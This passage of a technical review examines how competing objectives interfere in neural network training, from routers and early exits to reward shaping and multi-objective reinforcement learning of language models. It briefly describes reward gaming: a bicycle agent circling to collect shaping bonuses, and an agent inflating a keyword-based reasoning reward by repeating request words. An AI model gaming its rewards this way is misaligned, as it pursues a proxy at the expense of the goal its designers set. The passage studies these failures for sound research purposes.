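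A signal outside the gradient also needs tuning. *ID Balancing* (2026) criticizes the fixed step because it forces a choice between a quick response and a precise one, and proposes corrections that grow with the imbalance. Wang and colleagues had already tried a correction proportional to the error, which balanced the load slightly better but did not improve perplexity. The developers of the Beam model instead shrank the step gradually during training, which they say made routing much more stable.

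Balancing also doesn't remove every problem between a router and its experts. During the training of DeepSeek-V4, sudden jumps in the loss coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. After each jump, the developers temporarily used an older copy of the network's parameters to choose experts. This broke the immediate feedback between the router and the rest of the network and kept training stable, though they say they don't fully understand why it works.

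### Early exits and locally trained modules

An early exit is a classifier attached partway through a network, which lets the network stop there when an image is easy. Its loss trains all the layers before it, and the final classifier depends on those layers too. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (2018), Gao Huang and colleagues added a single early exit at different depths of a ResNet image classifier and compared the final classifier's accuracy with that of a network without one. Accuracy fell by up to 7%, and it fell more when the exit came earlier.

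Huang and colleagues suggest that the exit's loss makes early layers produce features that are useful for an immediate answer, at the expense of information that later layers need. In a DenseNet, where every layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, the harm to the final exit was much smaller. This supports their explanation, because later layers can recover information that one layer has discarded. But the two architectures differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these connections. Huang and colleagues built their own network, MSDNet, around such connections.

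Layer-by-layer training takes the same problem further. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021), Yulin Wang and colleagues split a ResNet into modules, gave each its own small classifier, and put a stop-gradient between neighboring modules. Each module then learned only from its local loss. This saves memory, because training never has to send a gradient back through the whole network. But the error on the CIFAR-10 photographs rose with every further division:

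| Number of separately trained modules | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 7.4% |
| 2 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 16.1% |
| 8 | 21.2% |
| 16 | 24.6% |

The early modules performed well on their own objective. A simple classifier recognized images more accurately from their outputs than from the same depth of an ordinarily trained network. The later modules improved very little on this, while the ordinary network kept improving and ended up more accurate. Yulin Wang and colleagues also estimated how much information about the correct label each module's output contained, and found that early modules had discarded some of it.

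An early module can improve at its own task by discarding information the whole network needs. Suppose it can pass on only two of three yes-or-no inputs. One input matches the correct answer 80% of the time. Neither of the other two predicts the answer alone, but the answer is "yes" exactly when they differ. A local classifier that can only add up weighted inputs gets at most 75% right from that pair, so the local loss favors keeping the 80% input and dropping one of the pair. A more capable final classifier could have combined the pair and been right every time. Without both inputs, it can't exceed 80%, however long the later modules train.

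As a remedy, Yulin Wang and colleagues propose InfoPro, which changes the local objective. Each module must help classify the image and also keep enough information for a small decoder to reconstruct the original. With 16 modules, this nearly halved the error, though it stayed well above that of ordinary training.

### Value functions

In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions and a value function predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. If an action leads to more reward than predicted, training makes that action more likely. The finished agent needs only the policy, so the value function's loss is an auxiliary objective when the two share a network. Features learned for the value function can help the policy or interfere with it.

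Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus explained one source of interference in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Two levels of a game can look alike at the start and call for the same first move, but if one is much longer, an accurate value function must assign them different values because they lead to different rewards. A network shared by the policy and the value function may then memorize details of individual levels, which makes the policy worse on new ones.

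Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tried to keep the benefit of sharing without the interference in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020). They gave the value function its own network and trained the policy for 32 rounds. Then they paused and trained the policy network to predict values as well, with six passes over the stored data and the loss

½ (predicted value − target value)² + β × KL(old policy, new policy)

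The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the action probabilities have moved. The second term therefore lets the value loss reshape the network's features while penalizing any change in the policy. One-sided projection protects the primary loss only to first order, but this penalty depends on the actual change in the policy, at least in situations the stored data cover.

Across 16 video games, with 100 million steps of play in each, the method learned considerably faster than PPO, a standard method in which the policy and value function share one network throughout. Reduced interference may not explain all of the gain, because the separation also let Cobbe and colleagues train the value function more often than the policy on the same data. They also tested a single-network version in which a stop-gradient kept the value loss from affecting the shared layers except during the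 pauses. This version did almost as well as the one with two networks, which suggests that the timing of the value gradient mattered more than the extra capacity.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Samuel Garcin and colleagues (2025) examined what the policy and value function learn when they have separate networks. The policy's network focused on information relevant to choosing actions, while the value function's network encoded future rewards and how the environment changes. Separate parameters remove gradient conflict between the two, but the researchers found that the value function still affected which situations the agent explored, and therefore the data the policy learned from.

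### Comparing the components

| Component | What it shares with the main objective | What goes wrong | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Router weights and earlier layers | Tokens go to less suitable experts | Balancing whole batches, or a bias outside the gradient |
| Early exit | The layers before the exit | Early features suit an immediate answer | Connections that bypass those layers |
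| Local module | No trained parameters, only its output | Later modules lack information | A local loss that also rewards keeping information |
| Value function | Features that the policy uses | Features fit rewards instead of actions | Separate networks, or separate phases of training |

The measures of harm aren't directly comparable, but the pattern makes sense. A token that goes to its second-best expert still carries its earlier content to the next layer, and balancing gives that expert more training. An early exit's loss competes with the final loss over the same layers, so the final loss can still preserve some of what the final output needs. In local training, the final loss has no influence on the early modules.

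A smaller loss weight is therefore not a general remedy. It works for routers mainly because the bias does most of the balancing instead. For an early exit, it would probably reduce the exit's own accuracy, which designers value because it lets the network stop sooner. It would have almost no effect on a local module, because only the local loss trains that module. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes the length of the steps but not their direction, and Adam largely cancels the change in length.

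Measuring gradient conflict can't detect the harm in local training either, unless someone computes the gradient that the stop-gradient blocks. Each module is updated only by its own loss, so there is no opposing gradient to measure, and the harm appears only in the modules that depend on its output.

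## What changes when the competing objectives are rewards?

A value function's loss can harm a policy only through the layers they share. The loss scores predictions, so it doesn't change which actions earn the most reward, and a large enough network could satisfy both objectives. But an auxiliary reward scores the same actions as the primary reward. If the two rewards favor different actions, no larger network or separate head can satisfy both, because the best behavior has changed.

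A reinforcement learning agent learns to choose actions that maximize its return,

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When an agent learns too slowly, designers often guide it by adding a bonus F to the primary reward R, a technique called reward shaping. The agent then maximizes the return from R + F, and the policy that does this best may do badly on R alone.

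### The bicycle that rode in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it collected a reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

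The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Every move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, so going straight from the first position to the goal earns 97. If each of the three forward moves before the goal also earns a bonus of 3, going straight earns 106, but a move forward and back, which used to lose 2 points, now gains 1. Without discounting, the agent can always earn more by delaying the goal for another round trip.

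Whether the bonus causes a problem depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, moving back and forth forever between the first two positions is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal is worth about 103, so the agent does better by going to the goal. With γ = 0.999, which gives more weight to the distant future, the values are about 501 and 106, so the agent does better by moving back and forth and never reaching the goal.

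Measuring gradient conflict might not reveal this failure. If the primary reward comes only on arrival, an agent that circles forever never receives it. Its estimate of the primary gradient is then zero, so the bonus gradient cannot conflict with it. Gating and one-sided projection would both let the bonus gradient through.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus can't change which policies are best if it has the form

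F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

The potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as the negative of the remaining distance to the goal. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions add 3 points to each forward move and subtract 3 from each backward move. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without any bonus.

To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

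(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. The bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Without discounting, the proof also requires every episode to end in a state with zero potential.

The bicycle then gains nothing by circling. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the half-lap that brings the bicycle 40 meters closer adds 40 and the other half subtracts 40. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the undiscounted case that the bonuses around any closed loop must sum to zero. With discounting, one lap of n steps from state s adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is not quite zero. But circling forever adds −Φ(s) in total, the same as riding to the goal.

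The condition is also necessary, in that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some task. Many such bonuses do no harm in a particular task, but a designer can't rule out harm without knowing the task in detail. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. Designers still run into such failures. Jeon, Heim and colleagues warn in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that naive rewards can conflict with the desired behavior and make a robot's performance erratic.

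Since the expected total bonus is the same for every policy, its exact gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is zero, so it can't conflict with the gradient of the primary objective. The bonus can still speed up learning because agents learn from limited experience, and the bonus gives them earlier information about distant rewards. In the ideal case, Φ(s) is the best return achievable from s. The expected reward for the next step, including the bonus, is then zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so the agent doesn't need to look beyond that step.

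Wiewiora describes the same effect in another way in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many agents keep an estimate of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that adding a potential-based bonus leads to the same updates as adding no bonus and using the potential to set the initial estimates. The bonus is therefore like a first guess that experience can correct.

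Designers can also reward subgoals this way. In one of Ng and colleagues' test worlds, an agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. They set a potential that rose with each flag by a fifth of the estimated length of the trip. This rewarded the agent for reaching each subgoal, but no policy could gain by pursuing the subgoals at the expense of the goal.

Designers can't rely on the theorem when they want the bonus to change behavior. A language model starts from the prompt and ends with a finished answer, so a potential-based bonus would add the same total, −Φ(prompt), to every answer. A bonus that favors short answers over long ones can't have this form, so it can change which answer is best.

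### Accuracy, clarity and conciseness

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied such bonuses by training language models on a task reward and one or two auxiliary rewards at once. Their main experiments used the 500 math problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and three rewards, each either 0 or 1. The accuracy reward required the correct final answer. The clarity reward required a marked final answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". The conciseness reward required an answer shorter than the average of all the model's training answers so far, so it became stricter as answers got shorter.

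With equal weights, a version of the model Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters at first improved on accuracy, from 2% to a peak of 50%. Accuracy then fell while answers became shorter and clearer. The table compares the end of that run with training on each reward alone:

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 989 |
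| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 89.3% | 59.7% | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 94.8% | 0.7% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 99.2% | 96.9% | 113 |

(Conciseness starts at 100% only because there is no average to compare with yet.)

If accuracy is the primary objective, the transfer gain from the two auxiliary rewards is about −18 percentage points. When Lu and Jiang trained on all three rewards, accuracy fell 14 points from its peak, compared with 6 when they trained on accuracy alone. Most of the decline therefore came from combining the rewards. The clarity reward added little, since training on accuracy alone had already made 89% of the answers clear. Training on conciseness alone produced two-token answers that solved none of the problems.

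Lu and Jiang tested nine established ways of combining the rewards, including equal weights, MGDA and GradNorm, and one of their own. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another rose. Across the ten methods and three small models, this happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell most under MGDA, 42 points from its peak, even though MGDA is designed to find steps that make no objective worse.

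The effect depended heavily on the model. Eighteen of the 19 cases occurred in the two Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen3-1.7B showed interference only with equal weights. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 51% in Ministral-8B, but rose from 31% to 80% in Qwen3-8B.

Other tasks showed the same pattern. When a model was rewarded for writing programs that worked and were short, its programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, and the share that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%. In another run, which rewarded summaries for matching a reference text and for being short, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of the content they should have covered.

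The cosine between gradients, the usual measure of gradient conflict, did not signal a problem in any of the three small models. The cosines between the three rewards' gradients were mostly zero or positive, and they moved toward zero during training. Lu and Jiang conclude that the objectives were only weakly related. That may be true, but gradients estimated from yes-or-no rewards on a sample of answers are likely to be noisy, and the noise could have hidden some real conflict.

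### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang looked for a better warning sign in the rewards themselves. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and s(y) for the answer's total score, which is the weighted sum of its rewards. Their analysis considers an idealized training step that raises the average score as much as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the current probabilities. The new probabilities are proportional to

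p(y) × exp(η s(y))

where η is the step size. For a small η, each probability changes by a factor of about 1 + η(s(y) − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. Answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. The average of any single reward r_m therefore changes by

η × [average of r_m(y) × (s(y) − s̄)] = η × Cov(r_m, s)

To first order, an objective improves when Cov(r_m, s) is positive, meaning that answers that do well on r_m tend to have high total scores, and declines when it is negative. When training uses many prompts, the average of this covariance over the prompts determines the change.

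For a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance splits into one part for each reward:

Cov(r_m, s) = λ₁ Cov(r_m, r₁) + λ₂ Cov(r_m, r₂) + …

One of these parts is the objective's covariance with itself, which is its variance and is never negative. The others can be negative, and they can outweigh the variance if another reward has a large enough weight.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers to a problem:

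| Answer | Share of answers | Score with equal weights | Score with conciseness weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| Short and wrong | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Long and correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy is 80%, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Half of the answers are short, and 30% are both short and correct, so the covariance between accuracy and conciseness is 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.10. With a weight of 1 on each reward, accuracy's covariance with the total score is 0.16 − 0.10 = +0.06, and accuracy rises. Doubling the weight on conciseness changes that covariance to 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, and accuracy falls, because a short wrong answer now scores higher than a long correct one (2 versus 1).

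The law describes only the next small step. In this example, repeated steps with the doubled weight would lower accuracy to about 79.5% and then raise it toward 100%, because short correct answers score highest. But if the model's only options are a long correct answer and a short wrong one, every step makes the wrong answer more likely, until the model gives almost nothing else. Even the equal weights in Lu and Jiang's experiment would not favor the correct answer here, since a long, clear, correct answer and a short, clear, wrong one earn the same total.

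### Does the law predict the declines?

In a test of instruction following, the law correctly flagged one objective, "helpfulness". The model received rewards for obeying checkable instructions, for conciseness, and for helpfulness, which was measured as a word count capped at 150. The covariance between helpfulness and the total score was the smallest of the three, and it was negative for 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended about 4 points below its starting value, while success at following instructions rose by 19 points.

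But the law did not predict the more serious failures. In the mathematics experiment, the covariance for accuracy was negative for fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy still fell from 50% to 36%. The programs and the summaries also got worse, even though their average covariances were positive.

Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law covering only one step. That can't be the whole explanation if the covariance stayed positive throughout, because the law would then predict that each step raised accuracy. An average over the run could hide a period when the covariance was negative. The idealized step also adjusts the probability of each answer separately, whereas a real update changes shared parameters and so affects answers to other problems. Lu and Jiang also calculated the covariances on training problems but measured accuracy on held-out ones. With only about 300 training problems,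 the model could improve on those and get worse on new ones.

Nor does the law explain why the Qwen3 models mostly escaped. For this, Lu and Jiang derived conditions under which

½ |gradient of V|² ≥ μ (V_best − V)

where V is the average total score and μ is a positive number. When this holds, the gradient can't vanish while V is below its best value, so training can't stall there. Their estimate of μ is smaller if the model rarely produces the best answer or if the gradients from different tokens cancel. They could not calculate it for real language models, and a high V does not protect every reward that goes into it, so this remains a possible explanation and not a tested one.

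A simpler explanation may be that accuracy falls when answers become too short for the model to work through the problem. Qwen3-8B still used about 650 tokens per answer at the end of training, while the other large models used about 100. In the one Qwen3-1.7B run with interference, answers had shrunk to about 210 tokens.

### Raising the weight of a declining objective

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, keeps a running average of how strongly each reward covaries with the weight that training gives to each answer. If the average c̄ is below a target c*, COVER raises that reward's weight:

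log λ ← log λ + step size × (c* − c̄)

If c̄ is at or above the target, COVER leaves the weight unchanged. It never lowers a weight, though raising one reduces the others' share of the total. Unlike MGDA and GradNorm, it doesn't need a separate gradient for each reward.

The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different targets for accuracy, averaged over three runs:

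| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 points | 95.9% |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 points | 97.9% |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 points | 94.6% |
| 0.30 | 61% | 38.3% | 11.7 points | 86.3% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 points | 85.9% |

COVER preserved some accuracy, but its best result was still 10 points below training on accuracy alone. It is also unclear how much the covariance contributed. The running average normally stayed between 0.05 and 0.16. A target of 0.15, within that range, didn't help. The targets that did help were so high that the average never reached them, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. A schedule that steadily increased the weight, or a larger constant weight, might have worked as well, but Lu and Jiang don't report either comparison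 for these problems.

The researchers tested constant weights on the instruction-following task by holding each weight at its average under COVER. This gave 67.6% success at following instructions, compared with 71.4% for COVER, which they take as a sign that timing matters. But the constant weights scored higher on helpfulness (76.4% against 72.9%), so the results may only reflect a different balance between the objectives.

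COVER worked best against gradual declines. In the programming task, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 points but lowered conciseness by 14 points. When the summaries collapsed, it raised the weight on coverage at every step, but too slowly to help. On grade-school word problems, where all the rewards could improve together, it ended no more than 2 points below equal weights on any objective. Results for the 7-billion-parameter model were erratic, and only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall in accuracy.

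### Separate rewards for reasoning and tool use

Rewards can also compete within a single answer. A language model that works as an agent writes out its reasoning and then calls tools, such as a search service, and developers may reward each part separately. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compares the gradients from reasoning tokens with those from tool-use tokens. The two were nearly at right angles, while gradients from the same kind of token pointed in similar directions across different attempts at a task. This agreement suggests that the right angles were not just noise.

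When two gradients are at right angles, a small step along their sum gives each objective the full first-order gain it would get from a step along its own gradient. Averaging halves the step, but doubling the learning rate restores it. The geometry alone therefore doesn't support the paper's inference that averaging the two gradients forces a compromise that suits neither objective. Any competition would have to come from curvature, the optimizer or the way the rewards assign credit to tokens.

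Du and colleagues addressed credit assignment in MCPDisCo, a 4-billion-parameter agent that can use 527 tools. Their tool reward checks whether a call has a valid format and names the right tool and inputs. Their reasoning reward depends on how many words in the reasoning match keywords from the user's request and on how similar each sentence is to the next. If training adds the two rewards together, a well-formed tool call also reinforces the reasoning before it, even when that reasoning is bad. Du and colleagues therefore used masks so that the reasoning reward trains only the reasoning tokens and the tool reward trains only the tokens for tool calls and final answers.

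The masks don't separate the parameters, since the same network produces both kinds of tokens. Du and colleagues therefore also applied PCGrad's projection to the two reward gradients whenever they conflicted. The table shows results on a benchmark of 95 everyday tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed | Success rate | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15 | 15.8% | 1,762 |
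| Masks without projection | 21 | 22.1% | 2,072 |
| No masks | 23 | 24.2% | 2,155 |
| Masks and projection | 25 | 26.3% | 1,664 |

The trained versions differ by only two to four tasks, and each result comes from a single run with live services whose behavior can change, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. It is also unclear what the version without masks did, because they label it the full method minus masking but elsewhere give its token count as that of ordinary training on the summed reward. If it was ordinary training, masks and projection together added only two completed tasks. On the harder of two levels in another benchmark, the full method had a 7.0% success rate, below the untrained model's 10.5%.

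The symmetric projection is also an odd fit for these two rewards. Du and colleagues treat reasoning and tool use as equally important, but their reasoning reward is a rough proxy and, as they note, doesn't check whether the reasoning is correct. An agent could raise it by repeating words from the request. Projection would then weaken the tool gradient to protect a reward that has no value in itself.

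Du and colleagues' gradient measurements also give little support to projection. In every trained version, the two gradients stayed close to perpendicular and occasionally conflicted. The full method accumulated less conflict than masks alone for much of the period shown, but more by the end. They caution against concluding that projection steadily reduces conflict.

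## Can parts of a network compete under a single loss?

In nearly all the cases so far, engineers had written a separate loss or reward for each competing objective. A subgoal that a network learns on its own has no separate loss, but parts of a network can still compete under a single loss because they share its gradient. Once one part predicts the data well, the others have less to learn from.

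### How one feature starves another

Suppose a classifier answers yes-or-no questions by adding up evidence from two features. Its score in favor of the correct answer is

m = 3w₁ + w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights it learns. Both features always point to the correct answer, but the first is three times as strong. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer is

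e = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

The gradient is −3e for w₁ and −e for w₂, so both weights learn from the same error, e. Raising either weight shrinks that error for both. The table shows the gradient for w₂ if w₂ stays at 0 while w₁ grows:

| w₁ | Probability of the correct answer | Size of the gradient for w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 0.182 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.047 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

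With w₁ at 2, the second feature receives about 1/200 of its original gradient, although it is as reliable as before. Separate parameters remove gradient conflict, but they do not prevent this kind of competition, since the two features already have separate weights.

If both weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, w₂ reaches about 0.46 after 100 steps. It reaches about 2.2 if the classifier is trained without the first feature. If the first feature then disappears from the data, the classifier trained with it gives the correct answer a probability of 61%, and the one trained without it gives 90%. If the first feature instead starts to point the wrong way, the classifier trained with it gets every answer wrong.

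The gradient never reaches zero, so w₂ keeps growing, though very slowly. Weight decay makes the shortfall permanent. With a penalty of 0.005(w₁² + w₂²), w₂ settles at about 3.4 without the first feature and 0.5 with it.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network when two features differ in strength and their learning is slightly coupled.

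One remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output, so that extreme confidence based on one feature lowers the loss less. In one test, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Color matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on gray images.

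The penalty did not stop the network from learning color. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the misleading color, both networks scored 9.4%. But the second network had also learned the shapes well enough to use them. The researchers tuned every method with access to the test images, so the scores show what the penalty can do under favorable conditions.

A second test used photographs of celebrities, and only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy at identifying hair color in the worst-scoring group from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Starvation can therefore help when the strong feature stays reliable. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that it then protects against memorizing weaker features that hold only in the training data.

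Slow learning alone is not evidence of starvation. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the idea of starvation to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It argues that "syntactic" directions with high curvature dominate the gradient and hold back "semantic" ones. But its proof approximates the loss by a quadratic function, and in that approximation the error along each direction of curvature shrinks at its own rate, regardless of the error along the others. Semantic learning would be just as slow if the syntactic error were already zero, unless that allowed a larger step size.

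### When a network neglects one of its inputs

Networks that combine sound and images often have a separate encoder for each. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) showed that when the network adds the encoders' contributions, only the shared prediction error links their training. If sound already identifies most examples, the image encoder receives little gradient.

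Their remedy shrinks the gradient of whichever encoder currently predicts better, and adds random noise to both encoders' gradients. They tested it on 7,442 short clips of actors expressing six emotions:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sound alone | 52.5% |
| Images alone | 41.9% |
| Both, ordinary joint training | 51.7% |
| Both, better encoder slowed | 59.0% |
| Both, added noise only | 60.2% |
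| Both, better encoder slowed and added noise | 61.9% |

Slowing the better encoder helped, as the starvation account predicts. But noise alone helped slightly more, even though it doesn't favor the weaker encoder. This fits the explanation in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (Wang, Tran and Feiszli, 2019), which attributes the same problem to memorization, which is easier for a larger network, and to different inputs beginning to overfit at different times.

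Testing each encoder separately after joint training gives stronger evidence of neglect. On a collection of everyday sounds and videos, the joint network was more accurate (49.1%) than networks trained only on sound (44.3%) or only on images (31.0%). But Peng and colleagues found that each of its encoders supported worse predictions than the same kind of encoder trained alone, and that the gap was larger for the image encoder.

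Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that a joint network can neglect one of two inputs even when both are informative. In their model, each encoder has one layer, and doubling its response to a class more than doubles the rate at which training strengthens that response. Small random differences at the start therefore become large. For example, if the growth rate is proportional to the square of the response, and two responses start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second is still at about 0.1 when the first reaches 1. By then the first encoder fits the class, so the error that drives training has shrunk and the second encoder barely improves.

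The joint network still reaches zero training error, but it fails on new examples where the input it learned to use for their class is uninformative. Its test error is roughly the average of the two single-input networks' errors, weighted by how often each input wins. For example, if those errors are 1% and 3% and the first input wins for 70% of classes, the joint error is about 1.6%, which is worse than using the first input alone.

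Huang and colleagues tested this on about 600,000 products, each with a photograph and a title. The better of the two single-input networks again beat the joint one. When they froze the jointly trained image encoder and added a new classifier, the resulting network had zero accuracy on some classes that an image-only network had recognized.

### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

Parts of a network can also compete when weight decay limits the total size of its parameters by penalizing large ones. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later starts getting the new ones right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorizes and forms quickly. The other computes the answer by a general rule and forms slowly, but with enough training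 data it can give equally confident answers using smaller parameters. Under weight decay, training therefore gradually strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorizing one.

A memorizing circuit needs larger parameters for every example it adds, whereas a general rule does not. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical amount of data. Varma and colleagues tested this on small transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They took a network that had learned the rule and continued training it on fewer of the same examples. Below a certain number of examples, its accuracy on new sums fell from near perfect to near zero. As they had predicted, this number barely changed with the strength of weight decay.

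They also trained 200 networks on dataset sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with intermediate accuracy, which suggests a mixture of the two circuits. This is weaker evidence because the theory was consistent with either a mixture or a clear winner.

Weight decay adds a second term to the loss, so this isn't quite competition under a single loss, but the prediction loss and the penalty both apply to both circuits. Grokking also sometimes occurs without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may then favor efficient circuits. The clean division into two circuits may be specific to such tasks. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the Pythia language models, memorization and generalization emerged at about the same time and depended on each other.

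### Learning from context and from weights

Two strategies can compete in one part of a network and help each other in another. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each input showed two labeled characters, then a third to identify. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, so the network could copy that character's label from the context. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

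To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the two labels in test inputs. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels. Later it used its memory to choose between the two labels shown. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training inputs.

The competition took place in the first layer. Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer at each checkpoint with the one from the end of training. Except in the earliest phase, this did not change the network's behavior, so the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it to the output, served both strategies. It also made learning from context easier. On data that only the context strategy could solve, a new network stalled, but one given the finished second layer learned quickly.

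They summarized the interaction in a small mathematical model with the loss

(L_context + μ) × L_memory + α × overlap

The slope of the first term with respect to L_context is L_memory, so the context strategy loses its training signal as the memory strategy improves, much like the second feature in the classifier example. That alone would leave the context strategy in place. The last term removes it by penalizing the network for having both strategies. Singh and colleagues added this penalty by assumption, so the model reproduces the competition in the first layer without explaining it.

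It did make a useful prediction, though. If μ is 0, the context strategy has no lasting disadvantage and should persist because it forms faster. Singh and colleagues approximated this condition by including in the context the exact image the network then had to identify. Learning from context persisted, and in a 12-layer network it showed no sign of fading.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tested the role of speed more directly. Its small transformers memorized their training tasks when given fewer than about 94 and developed a general circuit when given more. Slowing only the general circuit's learning, without changing the architecture, shifted this threshold.

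### Opposite effects without opposite goals

One part of a language model can counteract another. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the word after "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" should be "Mary". Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name above the repeated one in only 32% of cases, although its loss on ordinary text kept falling. The figure also fell below 50% in nine other training runs.

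Part of the cause was a group of attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) that copied the repeated name toward the output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from other prompts, the preference for the correct name improved in all four models tested. Another head, which lowers the score of the repeated name, developed later. In the three official models, transplanting the mature head into the early version of the model produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that full training eventually brought.

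The two kinds of heads push the same score in opposite directions, but training on the same loss produced both. Copying a name from earlier in a text is probably a good guess on average, and suppressing it helps in sentences like this one. Nothing in the experiment suggests that either kind of head has a goal. Showing that would require evidence that a part adjusts what it does to bring about some outcome, for example by changing its output when another part counteracts it. None of the experiments on features, encoders or circuits tested for this, and calling a feature "starved" means only that it received little gradient.

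Competition is also easy to infer from behavior alone. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model OLMo3-32B arithmetic examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its results on common benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determine which kind prevails. They could steer the outcome by selecting the data, which fits this explanation, but they did not identify the circuits. Changes on different tests were also only weakly correlated, so a single switch between two modes is unlikely.

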